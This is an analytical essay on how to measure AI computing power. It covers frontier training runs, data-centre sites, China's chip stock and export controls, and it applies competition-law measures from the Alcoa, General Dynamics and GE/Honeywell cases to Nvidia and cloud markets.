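Larger runs have probably happened since. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that one used 1.3 × 10^27 operations and includes a guess that it produced Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. On the same assumptions, that run would need 478,000 H100s for 90 days, or 2.4% of the computing power in operation in March 2026.

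Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues and the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the largest run's share of the stock would double every year, from about 1% at the end of 2025 to about 8% at the end of 2028. The forum post forecasts slower growth, to 2 × 10^28 operations in 2028, or about 3% of the stock at the end of that year.

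### Research and reassignment

The final training run uses a small part of the computing a developer needs. Denain and Wu compared spending on final training runs with total R&D spending on computing. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The latter two are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

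The MiniMax figure is the least certain because about 40% of the company's estimated training cost comes from one video model whose size it did not disclose. Without MiniMax's video models, the share is about 12%. The percentages are shares of cost, and experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so the final run's share of the computation is probably higher.

These shares imply a fleet much larger than the run uses. Running the 184,000 H100s for 90 days takes 397 million chip-hours, the same as running about 45,000 chips for a year. If that is a tenth of the developer's research computing, research needs about 450,000 H100e all year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, and a developer that did the same would need about 900,000 H100e. OpenAI's fleet averaged about that in 2025 if it grew at a steady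 rate between the year-end estimates. The close match is partly luck, since the size of OpenAI's largest run that year is not public.

Whoever controls chips can also move them from one job to another. OpenAI gave research a larger share of its computing power in 2024 than in 2025, and SpaceX moved all of Colossus 1 from its own AI developer to Anthropic. Nvidia designed about two-thirds of the stock, but it cannot assign chips to a training run after selling them, and its share of revenue doesn't show which customers could carry one out.

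### Chips in one place

If a frontier run needs only 1% to 3% of the stock, most companies can't train a frontier model because they lack enough chips that are networked together and under their control, not because the world has too few.

The record for computing power at a single site has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, according to Epoch AI. The table shows how long each record site would have taken to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, with the whole site running at 35% utilisation.

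| Date of record | Site and owner | H100e | Days for 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, xAI | 100,000 | 165 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, xAI | 200,000 | 83 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 300,000 | 55 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft | 370,000 | 45 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 470,000 | 35 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 690,000 | 24 |
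| May 2026 | Prometheus, Meta | 760,000 | 22 |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2, SpaceX | 1.1 million | 15 |

Doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3-fold a year, somewhat faster than the stock grows. The record site had roughly 3% of the world's operating computing power in September 2024 and 3.4% in March 2026.

From February to June 2025, Colossus 1 was the only surveyed site with at least 184,000 H100e. By the end of the year there were eight, together holding 2.3 million H100e, about 14% of the operating stock. Epoch AI lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, xAI and Google among their users. Meta joined that list in January 2026, when Prometheus grew to about 410,000 H100e. By early June 2026 the survey counted fourteen such sites, but only four were large enough to complete the forum post's 1.3 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. These counts are minimums, since the survey covers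 less than half of the stock.

A developer can get around the limit of a single site by training for longer or using several sites at once. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, which says the trend toward longer runs may end around 2027. Developers would then need more chips, in one cluster or several.

Training across sites is harder because the chips must combine their results after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, each of two sites must send the other about 2 terabytes per step. That takes 16 seconds over a 1-terabit-per-second link and under 2 seconds over a 10-terabit-per-second link. Inside a site, chips also share the work on each copy of the model and exchange data far more often, so each distant site usually needs its own complete copies.

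Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models on chips in several data centres in 2023, so training across sites works at the frontier. Pilz and colleagues expect the practice to spread because of the electricity a single site would need. If their trend continues, the largest single system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial site. Records of individual sites therefore give only a minimum for the computing power a developer can use in one run. A company that controls several large sites with fast links between them can combine at least part of its chips, so its total holdings matter again.

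### Rented chips and better algorithms

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic can control chips they don't own by renting them for a fixed period, on conditions the owner has agreed to. Companies can also rent chips in other countries. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. US rules would not let them import those chips. Counting only the chips inside China, or only the chips that Chinese companies own, misses these training runs.

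Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, disclosed 2.8 million chip-hours for its V3 model, less than 1% of the 397 million in the Grok 4 calculation. Part two of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, raises the DeepSeek figure by half because its author thinks Chinese developers have reasons to understate their computing. The higher figure is still only about 1% of the Grok 4 total. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute.

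Leading developers save computing power too. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. It adds that this probably won't happen again with GPT-6.

The savings from changes to model design seem small compared with the growth of training runs. Another forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, credits mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, with a two- to threefold gain, and five other well-known changes with less than 1.5-fold combined. Together, these gains multiply to at most 4.5-fold, less than one year's growth in frontier training compute. The estimate leaves out savings from better data or from training on a stronger model's answers. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million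 exchanges with Claude to use as training data.

Better algorithms and cheaper chips make any fixed level of training common within a few years. Epoch AI identifies Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data trained with more than 10^26 operations, an amount that takes about 37,000 H100s running for 90 days. It expects around 30 such models by the start of 2027. But developers with large fleets can use the same algorithms, so efficiency helps followers catch up with last year's models more than it helps them train this year's largest.

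### The case for sales

Sales matter most when the stock is young. When additions are 60% of the stock, this year's buyers will hold most of next year's stock. A developer that owned nothing at the start of a year can have one of the largest sites by the end, as the record table suggests. Meta's Prometheus had no working chips in September 2025 and was the largest surveyed site in February 2026.

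Yearly chip sales will also matter more if the leading developers take up the part of the stock they don't yet use. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 18% of the operating stock at the end of 2025. If their computing power grows fourfold a year and the stock grows 2.5-fold, their share will rise to 29%, 46% and 74% over the next three years. Epoch AI found that if the stock instead triples each year, their share would reach about 80% in five years. After that, the two companies could grow only about as fast as the world's stock, and their growth would be limited by how many chips factories make each year. Epoch AI estimates that continuing to grow fourfold would then require capital spending to more than double every year.

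However, today's stock influences next year's sales, because companies with many working chips earn revenue from them that pays for the next order. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, cites the researcher Lennart Heim for the view that an advantage in computing power compounds into a broader economic one. Outside investors weaken the link between stock and sales by paying for chips that a company's revenue could not cover.

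Governments can also act when chips are sold. Supporters of compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling computing hardware, value hardware partly because officials can license or refuse a shipment. Officials can rarely take back a chip that has already reached another country. The B30A is a Blackwell chip more than 12 times as powerful as the H20, and IFP treated the proposal to sell it to China as a decision about who gets a limited supply. If factories cannot make more chips, each one sold to China is one fewer for buyers elsewhere.

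### How much computing power China has

Applying either measure to export controls requires an estimate of how much computing power China already has. ChinaTalk counted chips by source in part one of its analysis and estimated 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The table compares ChinaTalk's medians with Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025.

| Source of computing power | ChinaTalk (H100e) | Epoch AI (H100e) |
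|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.36 million | about 1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 660,000 |
| Total inside China | 1.8 million | about 1.7 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | not counted |

About 200,000 H100e of the difference in the first row comes from smaller Chinese designers, such as Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin, which Epoch AI's ownership data exclude. The totals inside China are close to each other, at 8% to 9% of the world's stock, and are consistent with Epoch AI's separate figure of about 10% from customs records.

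Official Chinese figures lead to a similar answer. Trivium China (2026) reported that Inner Mongolia had 277 exaflops of AI computing power, about 17% of the national total, and compared that with Colossus 1. An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second. The 17% share implies a national total of about 1,630 exaflops. If Chinese officials count 16-bit operations, as the comparison with Colossus 1 implies, the total equals about 1.6 million H100s. It is unclear whether the total includes smuggled chips.

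Part two of ChinaTalk's analysis estimated the stock from demand and also got 2.8 million H100e, but the match is weak evidence because the result depends on a guess. The author estimated that China's AI work requires at least 558,000 H100e, then divided by 20%, his guess at the share of chips in use at any moment. A guess of 10% would give 5.6 million, and a guess of 30% would give 1.9 million.

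The demand estimate is more useful for understanding training. It puts all Chinese training at about 298 million H100e-hours a year, three-quarters of the 397 million in the Grok 4 calculation. Running around the clock, 1.8 million H100e would supply those 298 million hours in about a week. Training would then be limited by the supply of the strongest chips in large clusters, since ChinaTalk thinks developers reserve their best hardware, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, for training.

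Smuggling is the least certain part of the total inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reached its range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e by combining two calculations:

- The diversion calculation starts from alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI then allows for false allegations and for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the total. The median is 530,000.
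- The resale calculation multiplies the estimated number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. The median is 700,000.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that 136,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, while Epoch AI estimated 169,000. ChinaTalk based its figure on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI used much of the CNAS method for its resale calculation, so the three estimates are not independent. They differ mainly in the number of Blackwells among the chips.

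Trade records provide a separate check on these estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e at the price per H100e in the largest alleged diversion case, which involves employees of the server maker Supermicro. This covers only one route, so it supports the low end of Epoch AI's range but doesn't rule out the high end. Even a few hundred thousand H100e are enough to matter to policy, and CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling significantly undermines the controls.

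### What export controls do to a share

A country that receives no new chips keeps its stock but loses its share of the world total:

share after n years = share now ÷ G^n

Suppose a country holds 10% of the world's stock and can no longer buy chips. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the country's share falls to 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. If the stock grows only 1.2-fold a year, the share is still 8.3% after one year and 6.9% after two. Cutting off sales therefore lowers a country's share quickly only while everyone else is buying at a fast rate.

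China still has some supply of AI chips because it makes its own. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new AI computing power in China after exports of the H20 paused, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips, totaling 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million, totaling 23 million H100e. In computing power, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges.

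High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory, and most of the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that China's advanced factories could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if they made nothing else. The two estimates are compatible because a die needs fast memory to become a finished AI accelerator.

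US export decisions could add much more to China's stock than Huawei does. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The table below starts from 2 million H100e in China at the end of 2025, a tenth of the world's stock, and assumes a world stock of 50 million at the end of 2026. It leaves out smuggling in 2026 and smaller Chinese chip designers.

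| New chips for China in 2026 | China's stock, end of 2026 | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 million H100e | 4% |
| Huawei's output | 2.9 million | 6% |
| Huawei's output and 1 million H200s | 3.9 million | 8% |
| Huawei's output and 3 million H200s | 5.9 million | 12% |

One year's export decision could therefore determine whether China's share rises slightly or falls by almost half. This is the best evidence that sales matter, and it depends on the current rate of growth.

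Even as its share falls, a fixed stock of 2 million H100e could in theory carry out about eleven runs the size of Grok 4's at once. But if frontier runs grow fivefold a year, a 90-day run would need 920,000 H100s one year after Grok 4 and 4.6 million after two, so it would exceed the whole stock after about a year and a half. If a third of the growth came from longer runs, as it has since 2018, that would take a little over two years.

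Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that China already has enough computing power for frontier AI. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes him asking why Chinese companies could not use four or ten times as many chips, since AI is a parallel computing problem. Nvidia would gain from looser export rules, but the arithmetic supports his claim about the total. ChinaTalk objects that a single total is an incomplete measure, and evidence from individual sites supports that objection.

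The largest Chinese sites that Epoch AI has surveyed are much smaller than the American ones. Alibaba's Zhangbei site had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100e at a site in Inner Mongolia that ByteDance may use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 at Huawei's site nearby, which is 7% of Colossus 2. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans a site with 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. At half an H100 each, they would provide about 80,000 H100e.

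The Ulanqab site could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about 134 days at 35% utilisation. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so the run would probably take longer. At 20% utilisation it would take 235 days. The weaker chips also need more electricity for the same computing power. Horinger's 170 megawatts could power about 200,000 H100e of Blackwell chips, 2.5 times what Huawei's chips provide there.

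Chinese developers can avoid these limits by renting computing power. Epoch AI's survey lists a site at Nusajaya in Malaysia with 280,000 H100e, more than twice the size of any Chinese site above, though it gives no user. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent between 600,000 and 1.8 million H100e. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a much wider range of 670,000 to 9 million, with the low end more likely.

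ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Carnegie Endowment's account of Alibaba and ByteDance is evidence against this, and so is the way training works. The chips have to exchange data quickly with one another, but a developer in Beijing only needs to send instructions and training data to the site and collect the finished model.

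Rented chips are also the part of the stock that the US government could most easily deny to China. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, could attach conditions on cloud access to its chip export licences but has not historically done so. The Commerce Department was drafting such a rule in August 2026, according to Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule to Stop China Renting* (2026). If ChinaTalk's estimates are right, an effective rule would cut the computing power available to Chinese developers by more than a third, from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100e, without changing any designer's sales or the size of the world's stock.

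## Sales, capacity and stock as measures in competition law

Competition authorities usually start with sales, but for goods that last for years, sales alone may not show whether a seller can raise prices or shut out rivals. Metal sold decades ago can return to the market as scrap, and an engine in service can influence which engine an airline buys next. American and European officials have argued over these effects in cases about aluminium, coal and jet engines.

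### Recycled aluminium

The US government sued the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) in 1937 for monopolising the market for aluminium ingot, the bars of metal that factories turn into products. Alcoa was the only American producer of new ingot. It replied that it faced competition from imports and from ingot made of recycled scrap, and that the law did not forbid a monopoly that came from ordinary growth. Too few Supreme Court justices were qualified to hear the case, so the Second Circuit, an appeals court, decided it in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945).

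Judge Learned Hand's opinion gives Alcoa a share of 33%, 64% or over 90%, depending on whether the market includes recycled ingot and whether to count the ingot that Alcoa used in its own factories instead of selling. The percentages imply that for every 100 tons Alcoa made, it used about 72 itself and sold 28, while importers supplied about 11 tons and recyclers about 45.

| Calculation | Alcoa's metal | Competing metal | Alcoa's share |
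|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ingot Alcoa sold, against imports and recycled metal | 28 tons | 56 tons | 33% |
| All the ingot Alcoa made, against imports and recycled metal | 100 tons | 56 tons | 64% |
| All the ingot Alcoa made, against imports only | 100 tons | 11 tons | 90% |

The trial judge had used the first calculation. Hand thought that 90% was enough for a monopoly, 64% was doubtful and 33% was certainly too little, so the choice of calculation decided the case.

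Hand counted the metal Alcoa used itself because every pan or sheet Alcoa made reduced other factories' need for ingot. He left out recycled metal, although he agreed with the trial judge that each pound of it displaced a pound of new metal, and he thought it probably set a ceiling on Alcoa's price. His reason was that the recycled metal came from metal Alcoa had made and sold earlier. Alcoa knew that some of its output would come back as scrap, so it had a reason to consider that future supply when deciding how much to produce. In Hand's view, this put the recycled metal under Alcoa's control over a period of years.

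The weak point in Hand's reasoning is that products took between five and 25 years to return as scrap. By 1938 Alcoa could do nothing about a kettle made from metal it had sold in 1920. Hand replied that Alcoa only needed an incentive to make the best guess it could. His 90% therefore measures control over decades, while the 64% better describes the choices a buyer had in any one year. A later ruling on remedies, *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (S.D.N.Y. 1950), recounts that Hand's court held that Alcoa had illegally monopolised the ingot market.

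### Coal already promised to customers

Past sales can also overstate a company's strength. The mining company Material Service and its successor, General Dynamics, bought control of another coal producer, United Electric. In the Supreme Court case *United States v. General Dynamics Corp* (1974), the government tried to undo the purchase, relying mainly on past production figures that showed a concentrated industry. The number of coal producers in the region had fallen from 144 to 39, according to a case brief of the same name.

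The companies won by five votes to four. As LexPlug's *United States v. General Dynamics Corporation* explains, long-term contracts had come to dominate the coal business, so a mine's output mostly reflected contracts won years before. A company's ability to compete for the next contract depended on how much recoverable coal it had not yet promised. United Electric had little, because it had used up most of its reserves or committed them to existing customers. It could go on delivering a lot of coal without being much of a competitor for new business.

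The decision did not replace sales with stock as the general measure. The useful figure was United Electric's uncommitted reserves. Customers already had a claim on most of its coal, so its total reserves would have misled the court too.

### Jet engines in service and on order

The European Commission explicitly chose a stock measure when it blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, a maker of aircraft parts and smaller engines, in *General Electric/Honeywell* (2001). It measured GE's position in engines for large airliners by the installed base (engines already in service) and the order backlog (engines ordered but not yet delivered). It counted only engines for aircraft models still in production.

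The table combines the Commission's figures with the ones GE put forward. The shares for 1995 and for the additions since then come from engine counts in the decision.

| Measure | GE | Pratt & Whitney | Rolls-Royce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines in service, end of 1995 | 37% | 43% | 20% |
| Net additions, 1996 to 2000 | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| Engines in service, end of 2000 | 52.5% | 26.5% | 21% |
| Backlog, aircraft already in service | 65% | 16% | 19% |
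| Backlog, aircraft not yet in service | 38% | 21% | 40% |
| Whole backlog | 61% | 17% | 22% |

GE had won nearly three-quarters of the growth in engines in service over five years, but that raised its share of all engines in service only to about half. The number of engines had grown by about 12% a year, far more slowly than AI computing power grows now, so older engines still made up a large part of the total.

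The Commission gave two reasons for using the installed base. Airlines save money by running the same engine across a fleet, so a maker whose engines are already in the fleet has an advantage in the next sale. Engine makers also earn most of their profit from spare parts and maintenance, which pays for developing new engines. The Commission left out models no longer in production because airlines could not order them. For spare-parts income, it counted every engine in service, including old models, and estimated the present value of the future earnings.

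GE objected that the engine business was a bidding market with a few very large contracts, where past wins are weak evidence of who will win next. Leaving out old models also hid Pratt & Whitney's earlier success. GE complained that the Commission had ignored orders for aircraft not yet in service, where Rolls-Royce was slightly ahead.

GE and the Commission also disagreed over which company should be credited with an engine, and this affected GE's share more than the choice between counting engines in service and engines on order. Many of the engines came from CFMI, which GE owned equally with the French company Snecma. The Commission attributed all of CFMI's share to GE because Snecma sold no such engines on its own. GE claimed that counting only half would put its share well under 40%.

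GE challenged the decision in court, but *General Electric Company v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), a judgment of the Court of First Instance (now the General Court), left the ban in place. The court agreed that shares are less informative for engines than for everyday consumer goods, since a rival with a good product can win a large order at any time (*GE Honeywell*, the German text of the judgment). But it added that a company that keeps or increases its share for several years is showing real strength, even in a bidding market.

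The court also accepted the treatment of old models and new orders. Early orders for an aircraft can change sharply before it enters service. Only 936 engines were on order for aircraft not yet in service, against 5,466 for aircraft already flying, and *GE Honeywell* shows that including those 936 lowered GE's share of the backlog only from 65% to 60.9%. Airlines gave more mixed evidence on matching engines. United Airlines called matching an important factor, while Iberia said it counted when other considerations were balanced.

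The judges were asking whether the Commission had made a manifest error, so they could approve a measure without finding it the best one available. According to Goodman (2006), in *Court of First Instance Upholds Prohibition of General Electric/Honeywell*, the court upheld the ban because of three smaller markets: engines for large regional jets, engines for corporate jets and small marine gas turbines. It rejected the Commission's claims that the merger would strengthen GE in large engines and let it dominate aircraft electronics, so its approval of the engine shares was not the reason the ban survived.

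### What the guidelines say now

The 2023 merger guidelines of the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission let officials choose among several measures. Their section *Calculating Market Shares and Concentration* gives the following conditions for each.

| Measure | When the guidelines call it useful |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Often, because it is easy to obtain and shows what attracts customers |
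| Units sold | When a cheap product can replace an expensive one |
| Revenue from recently acquired customers | When buyers sign long contracts, face costs in switching or rarely reconsider |
| Capacity or reserves | When products are much alike and strength comes from the ability to expand output quickly |
| Number of users or frequency of use | When price plays little or no part in the exchange |

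The list does not include the installed base, but officials may use any measure that is informative about competition in the market and about "firms' future competitive significance". They may also adjust for recent or foreseeable changes that make a past share misleading, which is effectively the lesson of the coal case.

In the European Union, the Commission's 1997 notice on market definition treated sales as the usual basis for market shares and listed capacity, aerospace fleets and mining reserves as other useful indicators. The 2024 notice that replaced it keeps sales as the norm and still allows other measures where they suit the industry better. The Commission is separately rewriting its merger guidelines. Its 2026 draft gives more weight to the benefits of mergers (Law360, *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*), and it planned to finish the guidelines by the end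 of that year (Law360, *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*).

For AI chips, the clearest official uses of stock and capacity figures are in export control. The January 2026 US rule on H200 exports to China caps them at a fraction of the chip's cumulative US sales. An earlier rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration dropped that May, would have barred approved American cloud companies from placing more than 7% of their computing power in any one country outside a group of close allies.

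### Competing with one's own past output

Hand assumed that a monopolist could manage the future competition from its own products. In *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), the economist Ronald Coase argued that a seller of durable goods may have much less power than Hand assumed, because buyers can wait for lower prices.

Suppose ten customers each want one chip that lasts forever. The most eager would pay $10,000, the next $9,000, and so on down to $1,000, and each chip costs $1,000 to make. If the seller could set one price and never change it, it would charge $6,000, sell five chips and make a profit of $25,000. But once those five customers have their chips, the seller can make another $6,000 by cutting the price to $4,000 and selling two more, and then it has a reason to cut again. Customers who foresee this will refuse to pay $6,000. If the seller can make these cuts in quick succession,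 it will charge little more than its costs from the start.

Coase also described ways a seller can avoid this problem. It can rent the product out instead of selling it, because adding too many units would then lower the rent on everything it already owns. It can also promise to buy products back at a set price, or make products that wear out sooner.

Nvidia sells its chips, but three features of the market weaken the argument in its case. Chips improve quickly, so today's chip is a poor substitute for next year's. Improvement also gives buyers a reason to wait, but waiting is expensive when a chip earns back its price quickly, as an H100 bought in late 2023 did in about 17 months. Finally, while advanced production and fast memory are scarce, Nvidia can deliver only a limited number of chips, and customers have little reason to expect a sudden flood of cheap ones.

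As long as most of the world's AI computing power is new, owners of old chips have relatively little to offer buyers who find new ones too expensive. They would have far more to offer if growth in computing power slowed.

Google keeps most of its TPUs and rents out some of them through its cloud business, like the landowner in Coase's example who leases land instead of selling it. If Google cut its rental prices, it would also earn less on its older TPUs. Nvidia has already been paid for its old chips and loses nothing directly when their rental prices fall, though lower prices may make its customers less willing to buy the next generation.

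### Whether older chips hold down the price of new ones

Buyers currently gain little by turning to used chips. A used H100 sold for about $18,500 in early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a new B200 cost roughly $37,000, or $14,800 per H100-equivalent, so a buyer who mainly needed arithmetic performance paid less per unit of it with the new chip.

Used A100s are cheaper to buy than B200s, at $1,900 each or about $6,300 per H100e, but they need roughly three times as much electricity for the same computation. On Zeoli's estimate of $0.40 an hour for power and space, running one H100e of A100s for three years would cost about $35,000, compared with perhaps $12,000 for B200s. Including the purchase price, the total is about $41,000 for A100s and $27,000 for B200s. These prices come from thin markets and could be well off, but the gap is wide.

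Rented chips are a more realistic alternative, since a customer can use them without buying a server. In October 2026 an H100 rented for about $2.74 an hour. If H100s would serve equally well, a customer whose work depends on arithmetic speed has no reason to pay more than 2.5 times that, or about $6.85, for a B200. For AI agents, one estimate puts a GB300 at 25 times an H100, which raises the ceiling to about $68. H100 rentals therefore limit the price of newer chips for work that depends on arithmetic speed, but hardly at all for AI agents.

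Large customers already pay more than the lower ceiling. If the GPUs that Google agreed to rent from SpaceX are Blackwells, the price is about $11 an hour each. Google may be paying extra for a large block of connected chips, which scattered H100s cannot replace.

Even where older chips compete with new ones, an authority would have to decide whether to count them. In the four quarters to September 2025, Nvidia sold 62% of all new AI computing power. Those sales were 43% of all the AI computing power sold up to then, so counting every older chip as a rival to Nvidia's new ones would make Nvidia look much weaker. Hand's reasoning would remove the old Nvidia chips from the market, because Nvidia made them. That reasoning fits chips less well than aluminium. Alcoa had good reason to plan for scrap that would return in 20 years, but a chip designer can rely on its next generation to make most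 of its older chips less attractive. The better test is whether customers would turn to older chips, whoever made them, if new ones became more expensive.

### Which measure suits which question

Recent sales and new orders are the best measures for an authority asking whether Nvidia has power over chip buyers. A company that wants accelerators today can buy only from designers that will supply it, and chips sold to someone else in 2023 do not add to its options. New orders also show a change of supplier earlier than the installed stock does. Before most of the chips had been made, Anthropic's $21 billion of TPU orders showed that a large customer could buy from someone other than Nvidia.

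Revenue may overstate Nvidia's position because Google pays far less per H100e than Nvidia's customers do. The US guidelines suggest counting units when a cheap product can replace an expensive one. The nearest equivalent for chips is computing power, and Nvidia sold 65.5% of it in the last quarter of 2025. That share is the right measure only for buyers who can get Google's TPUs, and until 2026 almost nobody outside Google could. For everyone else, Nvidia's 87% share of spending excluding in-house chips was the better guide. The guidelines count companies that supply themselves only to the extent that this reflects their competitive significance, so an authority could defend either approach depending on which customers it was protecting.

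Capacity is the right measure for cloud services, because an hour on an H100 is much the same product from any cloud, and a company with idle chips can respond quickly when a rival raises its price. But the total number of chips a company owns is a poor guide to the capacity it can offer cloud customers. On Epoch AI's assumptions, only about 1.1 million of the 5 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025 were running cloud customers' work other than Gemini, and customers had presumably reserved much of that.

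The coal case applies almost directly to computing power. Suppose a cloud company has 2 million H100e, 90% of it under long contracts, and a smaller rival has 500,000, 40% of it under contract. The larger company has 80% of their combined stock but can offer new customers only 200,000 H100e, while the rival can offer 300,000. Public data on owners do not show how much capacity is free, so an authority would have to ask the companies for their contracts.

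It would also have to consider owners that do not normally rent out chips. Under the US guidelines, a company counts as a market participant if it would very likely enter quickly without large unrecoverable costs. SpaceX's rental of Colossus 1 to Anthropic shows that an owner of AI chips can do so. Meta, which had about 1.7 million H100e running at the end of 2025, is another possible entrant, although according to the guidelines, capacity in use elsewhere may not be available.

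The installed base matters most for lock-in, meaning the cost of leaving a supplier. Developers have written much of their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a company with many Nvidia chips has engineers who know how to use them. Airlines similarly prefer engines they already maintain. Unlike an engine model, CUDA carries over from one generation of chips to the next. An authority that left out chips no longer on sale, as the Commission did with aircraft, would therefore underestimate customers' lock-in to Nvidia.

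The Commission's other argument fits Nvidia poorly. GE earned money from its engines for decades after selling them, whereas software and cloud services bring in only a few percent of Nvidia's compute revenue. Long-term income from old chips goes mainly to the cloud companies that own them. Lock-in is also weaker for the largest customers. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which suggests that a developer with enough engineers can switch at least part of its work to other chips. For a smaller company with software written only for Nvidia, the chips it already has may predict its next purchase better than any designer's share of this year's sales.
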